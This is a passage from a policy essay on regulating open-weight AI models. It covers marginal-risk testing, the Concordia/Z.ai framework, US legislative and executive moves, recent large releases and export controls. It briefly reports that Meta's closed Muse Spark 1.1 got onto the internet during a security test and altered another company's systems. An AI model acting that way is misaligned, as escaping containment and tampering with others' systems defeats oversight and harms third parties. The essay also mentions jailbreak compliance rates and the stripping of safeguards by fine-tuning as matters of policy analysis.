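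Their method starts with a specific threat and attacker. The analyst works out how much of that risk exists without open models and how well current defences contain it. The analyst then asks what risk open models add, how easily society could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer rests on. When the researchers checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps, six were incomplete. They concluded that those six had not shown an increase in risk, not that they were wrong.

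In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk of open models varied with the threat. The risk was considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let unskilled users produce them easily and nobody can recall the models. They judged the risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, partly because they knew of no case in which an attacker had used an open model this way. Researchers have since used GLM-5.3 to produce Firefox exploits for about $1,000 each, and an analyst today would have to take account of that.

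The baseline rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger model. Suppose evaluators score dangerous ability in points, the best open model scores 40, and a regulator allows any release that scores no more than 5 points higher. Five developers in turn could publish models scoring 45, 50, 55, 60 and 65. Each would pass, though the regulator might not have allowed a jump from 40 to 65. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too.

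An absolute limit has the opposite weakness. If the limit is 60 and a developer outside the regulator's reach has already published a model that scores 65, stopping a domestic model with the same score protects people very little, though it could help somewhat if the domestic model were cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune. The main effect might be that everyone who wants an open model of that quality uses the foreign one.

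A marginal-risk estimate alone also isn't enough to decide whether to publish. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their method leaves out the benefits of release, the downsides of withholding a model, and dangers that nobody has thought of.

### Lower limits for open models

The framework that Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026 combines a worst-case fine-tuning test with a comparison against existing tools and closed models. Tse and colleagues write that a model that outperforms the best closed models should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simplified tests.

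The framework's threshold depends on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The first two factors are riskier for open models, so the framework sets a lower capability limit for them. Society's ability to withstand the harm can change. For instance, if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen every order, a model that was previously too dangerous to publish might become acceptable.

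The framework sorts models into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions that other people have altered to cause harm, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a model moves into the red zone after publication, Tse and colleagues can suggest only measures that other parties could take, such as the sites that host copies.

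Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. It first gave the model to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations. According to SmarterX, the American company Thinking Machines Lab has proposed a similar path from monitored access to full publication.

The framework leaves the hardest choice to the developer, because it recommends an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each of the four factors. This is reasonable for voluntary guidance, since nobody can yet measure society's resilience on the same scale as a model's knowledge of viruses. A law would need something more definite, because two honest developers could follow the framework, test the same model and disagree about whether to publish it.

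### The letter and Anthropic's reply

Testing became a political issue in July 2026, after Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 came close to matching the leading American models at a much lower price. The Trump administration considered measures against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

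The industry responded on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its first 25 signatories included Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and Google and OpenAI joined within days. They conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also fail or be breached. They urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

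The letter praised the rigorous evaluation that open weights make possible and did not reject testing. It called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That phrase could include a laboratory result showing that a model can help make a weapon, or it could mean only attacks that have already happened. The second reading would rule out most testing requirements, because they are meant to find dangers before anyone is harmed.

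Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He proposed mandatory tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would cover cyber risks, biological risks and alignment risks (the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He disagreed with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted tests to settle such questions.

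Testing before release can show whether a model finds software flaws or explains how to grow a virus, but not whether defenders will use those abilities better than attackers. That depends on how quickly hospitals install updates and governments produce vaccines.

The blog Techdirt (2026) replied that Amodei was opposing a ban on open models while asking the government to ban the conditions that make good ones possible. It was mainly criticizing another of his proposals, a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Techdirt argued that if tests catch dangerous models regardless of how developers built them, stopping distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. But Amodei had defended the crackdown mainly as a way to keep China's government from catching up, which safety tests would not do.

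Techdirt's objection to testing itself was that legal mandates can turn into expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warned that safety rules could entrench the leading firms. The size of this problem depends on which companies are exempt. A test like OpenAI's might cost a few million dollars in computing, plus the time of scarce experts. That is a small addition to $100 million in training costs, but a large one for a company that spent $5 million training an efficient model with similar abilities. A threshold based on capability would cover both companies.

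### Why the White House left open models out

President Trump signed an order in June that asks companies to submit advanced models for government tests up to 30 days before release. In August, the White House showed companies the framework for these voluntary tests but did not publish it. According to American press reports cited in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities. Open models might face review later if their abilities jump.

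Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two likely reasons. The government wants American companies to publish more models that can compete with China's, and a review might be pointless if anyone can remove the safeguards afterwards. The second reason doesn't apply if reviewers remove the safeguards before testing the model.

The choice of test could reverse the ranking of two models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites CAISI's 2025 finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests under common jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. The American models would score better on a test of refusals. That difference would matter little in a worst-case fine-tuning test, which an open model that refuses well might fail because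 it knows more about pathogens.

MacCarthy (2026) argued in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the letter's campaign had gone too far. He thought a ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but that this did not justify exempting them from risk reviews. He gave the example of Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of a later version, and he thought it made no sense to exempt that version from the same testing.

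He was less persuasive about removable safeguards. He replied that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation, which is sometimes true, but a closed provider can cut those users off. He argued more persuasively that reviews need consequences, so the government should ban models that fail. The government could enforce such a ban against hosting sites and cloud companies even if it missed some private copies.

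### Proposals in Congress

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 with fellow Democrats Brian Schatz and Andy Kim (PYMNTS, *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*). The bill would require safety testing before companies release new models (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says AI safety can't wait*). Warner criticised a rival bipartisan bill for concentrating on disclosure after an incident. He said that Congress could not wait for an incident and then look for a fix (The Straits Times, *'I'm not a doomer'*).

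That argument is particularly strong for open weights. In 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its closed models, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. It could not have cut off their access to a model they had already downloaded. But Warner and four other senators complained that such sudden, unexplained restrictions drive customers towards Chinese open models, which no American official can switch off. They asked for a predictable process set by statute.

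A Republican objection blocked Warner's AI safety bill in the Senate, and he promised to keep pushing it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Senate negotiators also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released principles in October that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*).

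Democrats will hold at least 56 Senate seats from January, according to Lau and colleagues, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Any of these proposals could leave open release largely intact or severely restrict it, depending on whether testers remove a model's safeguards before testing it and what score counts as a failure.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies that signed the White House's voluntary accord, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December to monitor model safety. None of the announced milestones requires a model to pass a test before release.

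### Testing as a route to more open releases

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, wants more American models published, but only after evaluation. The leading AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. The institute proposes that, in return, the companies should commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

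Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models 36.5 per cent. The institute attributes the gap partly to American companies publishing models too irregularly for developers to plan around them.

A suitable model would have to be good enough to beat Chinese rivals, safe enough to publish, and not so revealing that it helps competitors copy a company's best work. The institute thinks such models exist but admits that the range is narrow. That range could disappear if Chinese open models become dangerous after fine-tuning, because an American model good enough to beat them would probably be dangerous too. Evaluators would then have to fail it or pass it because the danger already exists.

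### When only the closed model passes

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law bars any release that gives an attacker more than 50 points of dangerous help. Account checks and filters on a closed model halve the help an attacker can get. The published version's only safeguard is its refusals, which the attacker removes.

| Dangerous ability in the weights | What an attacker gets from the closed model | What an attacker gets from the published weights | Result |
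|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 20 | 40 | Both releases pass |
| 70 points | 35 | 70 | Only the closed release passes |
| 110 points | 55 | 110 | Both releases fail |

Although the law does not mention open weights, it stops open release at 50 points and closed release at 100. OpenAI's own decisions in 2025 followed a similar pattern. It treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as having High capability in biology and released it with safeguards. It published the weights of gpt-oss after concluding that the model stayed below High even when fine-tuned for harm.

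A legislature would do better to test the closed model's safeguards as aggressively as the open model's weights than to test both models without safeguards. Testing both without safeguards would treat them alike, but nobody could then release the 70-point model in any form, and customers would lose a product from which attackers could get only 35 points of help. The open letter was right that closed systems fail too, so the closed model should not pass either if testers could get 65 points of help from it by tricking its filters.

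Opponents can fairly call the result for the 70-point model a ban, because its developer would have to publish a worse model or none. Training the model to refuse more requests would not help it pass, since the test removes refusals. Filtering the training data might lower a score in biology but would help much less in cybersecurity.

The test would also not account for what defenders lose when a model isn't released. According to The Next Web, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after the July attack because American closed tools had refused to analyse the attackers' code. The safeguards that let a closed model pass the test can hinder legitimate security work. According to Techdirt, vetting technologies in advance has tended to work badly and can leave the market to foreign competitors.

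Supporters of testing think the same result shows that the rule is working. The 70-point model fails because of what strangers could do with it, and its developer can still sell access. MacCarthy thinks a review would be ineffective without the power to stop such a release. Amodei wants tests to determine whether an open model's risks can be reduced, which implies that sometimes they can't. A developer can also publish a withheld model later, once defences improve.

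The two sides mostly agree that the rule would ban publication only of models above a certain level of danger. This is the narrower of the claims critics made about SB 1047. They disagree about whether the danger at that level is great enough to justify losing the benefits of publishing those models, and they can't settle that with a test score.

If the limit stayed fixed, the ban would also cover more models over time. Wallace and colleagues expect that, if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models may reach High capability. A limit that stops a handful of models in its first year could later stop most useful new open models, unless researchers find safeguards that survive fine-tuning or society gets better at withstanding attacks. A limit based on marginal risk would not tighten over time, but it would let the danger rise with each release.

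## What developers have released since the rules arrived

Developers have published larger open-weight models since the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. If legal duties ended open-weight release, large open models should have become rarer after those dates. OpenAI released gpt-oss in the month the EU duties started. Between July and October 2026, a Chinese, an American and a French company each published a model with more than 800 billion parameters.

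### The largest releases

| Weights published | Model and developer | Parameters (active) | Licence | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3, Mistral | 675 billion (41 billion) | Apache 2.0 | Among the best open models, by Mistral's account |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3, Moonshot | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | Custom, limits on hosting | Close on popular benchmarks, far behind on cyber |
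| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, Meta | 30 billion | Apache 2.0 | Much smaller than the leading models |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, Meta | 816 billion (42 billion) | Custom, limits on hosting | Best American open model, by Meta's account, but behind Meta's closed ones |
| 29 October 2026 | Mistral Large 4, Mistral | About 1 trillion (52 billion) | Modified MIT, limits on hosting | Best Western open model, by Mistral's account, but behind Chinese ones |

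Kimi K3 came closest to the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026), it scored near Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks, but was far behind frontier models in an independent British test of cyber abilities and was also weaker at mathematics. The Decoder says this may be because Moonshot trained K3 on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic and American officials have accused the company of doing this with Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*.

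Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe's AI ambitions* gave 27 October as the release date for Mistral Large 4. The weights appeared on Hugging Face two days later, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral had said it would first let cybersecurity experts and government authorities test a version with fewer restrictions. Such testing comes closer to measuring the worst case than the 96.6 per cent refusal rate for malicious cyber requests that the company advertised. Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier.

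Other Chinese developers kept publishing models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June and began a staged release of GLM-5.3 in August, three months before it published a risk framework for open models with Concordia AI. By December Moonshot had followed K3 with the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Free to download, not free to resell

The three largest models in the table all have licences that protect the developer's income from selling access. A company that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially. Meta set the same figure for companies that want to sell access to Muse Spark Open, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*, while DeepSeek uses permissive licences without a revenue limit. Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone who offers Large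 4 as a service.

Mistral used to license its models more permissively. It released its previous flagship under the Apache 2.0 licence (Mistral AI, *Mistral 3*) and did the same with a smaller model (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026).

Under EU law, these terms probably disqualify all three models from the open-source exemption. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* suggests that Meta's open releases fit the exemption, which seems right for Muse Glimmer but not for Muse Spark Open. If a model has systemic risk, it would not have qualified for the exemption anyway. Otherwise, its developer accepted extra paperwork to keep control of the hosting market, which suggests that the paperwork costs less than the revenue the developer would have lost by giving up that control.

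### Which laws could cover these models

The compute thresholds in frontier laws translate roughly into amounts of training text, assuming six FLOP per active parameter for each token, the rate used earlier to estimate the cost of fine-tuning.

| Model | Tokens to reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | Tokens to reach California's 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | 32 trillion | 320 trillion |
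| Muse Spark Open | 40 trillion | 400 trillion |

By the same arithmetic, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16 trillion tokens in 2024. Kimi K3 therefore very likely crosses the EU threshold for systemic risk, and the other two may. None of the three is likely to be near California's threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of compute, but it would have to multiply the total several times to push any of them over California's threshold.

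So SB 53 probably did not apply to any of these releases, although Meta may have duties under it for larger models it keeps closed. New York's amended RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

The European evidence is better. If Large 4 is above the threshold, Mistral published a trillion-parameter model while bound by the release promise in the EU's Code of Practice. But according to news.at, Mistral has not stated in its documents how it classes the model under the AI Act. Moonshot's K3 is more clearly above the threshold, but its release is weaker evidence because Moonshot may doubt that the Commission would pursue a Chinese company that has not signed the Code.

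### Meta closes a model and opens it again

Timothy B. Lee had used Meta as his main example of a company that SB 1047 would stop from publishing model weights. Meta stopped for a while in April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called this a sharp break with the approach Meta had championed for years.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, gave safety as a reason for not open-sourcing Muse Spark. The model had set off internal alerts during development, particularly about biological risks. Wang said a company can reduce such risks in its own products, but "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model" (Observer, *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'*, 2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* supports this account. The company judged that the model's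 chemical and biological abilities would probably count as "high risk" without safeguards. It then added safeguards and released the model inside its Meta AI assistant. A pre-release test of the kind Amodei proposed might have led to the same decision, which no law required.

Meta also had commercial reasons for keeping Muse Spark closed. It planned to spend between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, and The Decoder expected that such spending would eventually have to pay for itself. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* attributes the change of strategy to the poor reception of Llama 4, the open model Meta had released a year earlier. An analyst in Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI* thought Meta needed a reliable model of its own for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Wang's explanation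 is more flattering to Meta but compatible with these commercial reasons, which might have led the company to keep Muse Spark closed even if the model had been harmless.

Fear of distillation is a weaker explanation for keeping weights private. Mark Zuckerberg has defended distillation, saying people should be free to learn from anything they can observe, and the licence for Muse Spark Open allows developers to distil smaller models from it. Keeping weights private also offers only limited protection. Moonshot is accused of learning from Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic never published.

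Zuckerberg complained in August that American companies face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model, champions open-weight push* (2026). Those restrictions are a different burden from a duty to prevent misuse.

By then Meta was publishing again. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* reports that it released Muse Glimmer, distilled from a newer model called Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark Open followed in October. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that this model is based on version 1.2, with further safety training for use outside Meta's own controls. Meta said the model had passed release criteria derived from the company's safety framework, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026).

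The extra training alone does not resolve Wang's objection from June, since outsiders can undo it. Passing the criteria would resolve the objection only if Meta had tested the model with its refusals removed, or had found that version 1.2 lacked the dangerous knowledge.

Meta announced two stronger closed models, Wonder and Wonder Full, three days before it released Muse Spark Open, according to ETV Bharat's *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (2026). Wang said that Meta generally keeps its most advanced technology closed for security and performance reasons. Without SB 1047, Meta arrived at much the same split between closed and open models that Lee had expected the bill to cause. Had the bill been in force in April, its critics would probably have cited Muse Spark as proof that they were right.

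Competition seems to have done more than law to bring Meta back to open-weight release. The Indian Express editorial *Meta's open-weight gambit points to AI's changing global play* interprets the October release as an attempt to regain ground from Chinese developers. Meta's new model still trailed K3, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 on a test of coding in a terminal.

Regulation did change an earlier Meta release. In July 2024 the company said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It continued to offer text-only Llama models there. This is evidence that legal uncertainty can make a developer withhold a model from one region, but Meta's main dispute with European regulators was about whether privacy law let it train on Europeans' posts, not about what others might do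 with the weights.

### Why the record is a weak test

Since SB 1047 was vetoed, neither Congress nor any state has enacted a duty like the bill's to prevent harm from modified copies of a model, so developers have never had to decide whether to publish under such a duty in the United States. They have published under a disclosure law that probably did not cover their open models, and under European duties that the Commission could not enforce until August 2026. Muse Spark Open and Mistral Large 4 came out less than three months after enforcement became possible. Companies' lawyers may become more cautious once the Commission has fined a developer.

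The record also includes only the models that developers published, so it omits any that a company quietly decided not to release or would otherwise have trained and published.

Visible signs that the rules deter open release might include training models just below a legal threshold, excluding the EU in licences, and leaving a long gap between selling access and publishing the weights. Moonshot published K3's weights ten days after launching the model, and Mistral published Large 4's after 23 days, so neither seems to have delayed long over legal doubts. Meta took six months from the first Muse Spark to the open version, but it had given other reasons for waiting.

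The prediction is now about the federal FRONTIER Act. In July 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* described the first analysis of the bill he had seen. That analysis concluded that the bill would not kill open source but was still awful because the regulator could move the thresholds. Under the bill as introduced, however, the regulator could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. Mowshowitz himself thinks no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks and guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government decides. He is right that a bill cannot do both, but many developers would be satisfied with less than that guarantee, such as a law that set out in advance which test results would stop a release.

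### When a rule changes the decision

Qiu and colleagues model the effect of a rule more generally, as a game between two players. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty for models that fall short. The "generalist", a company such as Meta, chooses how open to make its finished model, on a scale from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open, with no restrictions on use). The "specialist", perhaps a start-up, then decides how much to invest in fine-tuning it. The players also bargain over how to divide the revenue.

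The penalty represents the cost of duties from which open-source models are exempt, as in the EU's lower tier. The generalist keeps its model closed if

p < θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

Here p is the penalty and θ is the openness threshold. The model's performance is α₀ before fine-tuning and α₁ afterwards. The generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model is δ, its gain in reputation from an open one is ε, and c is the cost of running the model relative to revenue. The right-hand side is what the generalist would lose by opening the model far enough to qualify. The generalist would give up revenue and pay to document and release the model, but it would gain reputation and no longer have to pay to run the model for everyone.

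Suppose fine-tuning adds almost nothing, so α₀ and α₁ are equal, and that the threshold is 0.5, revenue is split evenly, ε is 0.15 and c is 0.01. A model with a performance of 1 then stays closed unless the penalty is at least 0.67, and a model with a performance of 5 stays closed unless it is at least 3.35. A penalty that opens a weak model may therefore leave a strong one closed, with its developer paying the penalty as a business expense. If both the threshold and the penalty are very high, the generalist may withdraw the model. With a weak model, however, the right penalty can leave both players better off, because fine-tuning then adds enough revenue for them to share.

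A duty to prevent misuse would instead discourage open release by penalising it. Qiu and colleagues do not analyse this case, but their reasoning applies to it. Suppose a developer would earn $30 million more by publishing a model than by keeping it closed. An expected penalty of $20 million would not change its decision, but one of $40 million would. A developer that would earn more from subscriptions would keep its model closed even without a penalty. The duty would therefore change the decision only for developers that would otherwise publish and whose expected penalty exceeds their gain from publishing.

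Moonshot may have had unusually much to gain from publishing K3's weights. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after launching K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights allowed other companies to run the model on their own machines. In the game, this corresponds to a high c. American limits on chip exports may therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish, whereas Meta can afford to run its own models for billions of users.

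The game leaves out safety risks. It also has only one developer of general-purpose models, so it cannot show how a rival's open release affects a company's decision. Rivals' open releases seem to have mattered a great deal to Meta.

### Foreign models and the reach of a domestic rule

A law can stop the companies it covers from publishing models, but foreign models remain available. On 3 December 2026, the best American open model trailed the best Chinese one by 84 days, according to Raschka's figures. If a federal law had kept every American open model off the internet, the most capable open model available that day would still have been the Chinese one.

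A domestic rule may still achieve something, because Chinese open models trail the best closed models in cyber abilities. Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 is just over half a year behind. If an American company wanted to publish a model with the cyber abilities of the best closed ones, no Chinese open model could yet replace it. Stopping the release would give defenders roughly that long to prepare, provided the lag held.

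*Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma, 2026) examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether it could work, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a country's control over the technology it depends on. Governments can easily identify domestic publishers, but a ban aimed only at them would leave foreign models in circulation. To restrict those, a government would have to act against the companies that host them or the people who use them.

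Companies that host the models are the more practical target for regulation. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers lose control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware may be one. K3's weights take up about 1.4 terabytes and need a server with many chips, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*, so most customers will rent access from a cloud company. A government can regulate the cloud companies in its territory. The EU, for instance, could restrict the access to GLM-5.3 that Mistral has been selling since August.

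Such a rule would miss an attacker who owns suitable hardware, which is becoming easier to get. Muse Spark Open runs on two Apple desktop computers.

Export controls on the weights themselves would be much harsher on domestic publishers. According to Khawam, the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. A developer that posts weights for anonymous download is even less able to exclude foreigners. If the same requirement applied to an open model and the government refused a licence, the developer could not lawfully publish the model, even for Americans.

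Such a rule would not bind Moonshot in the same way. A foreign developer that earns money from American or European customers risks losing that income if it ignores their governments, and K3's licence gives Moonshot a reason to seek agreements with large hosting companies. But cutting off those agreements would mainly reduce Moonshot's income, and anyone who had already downloaded K3 could keep using it.
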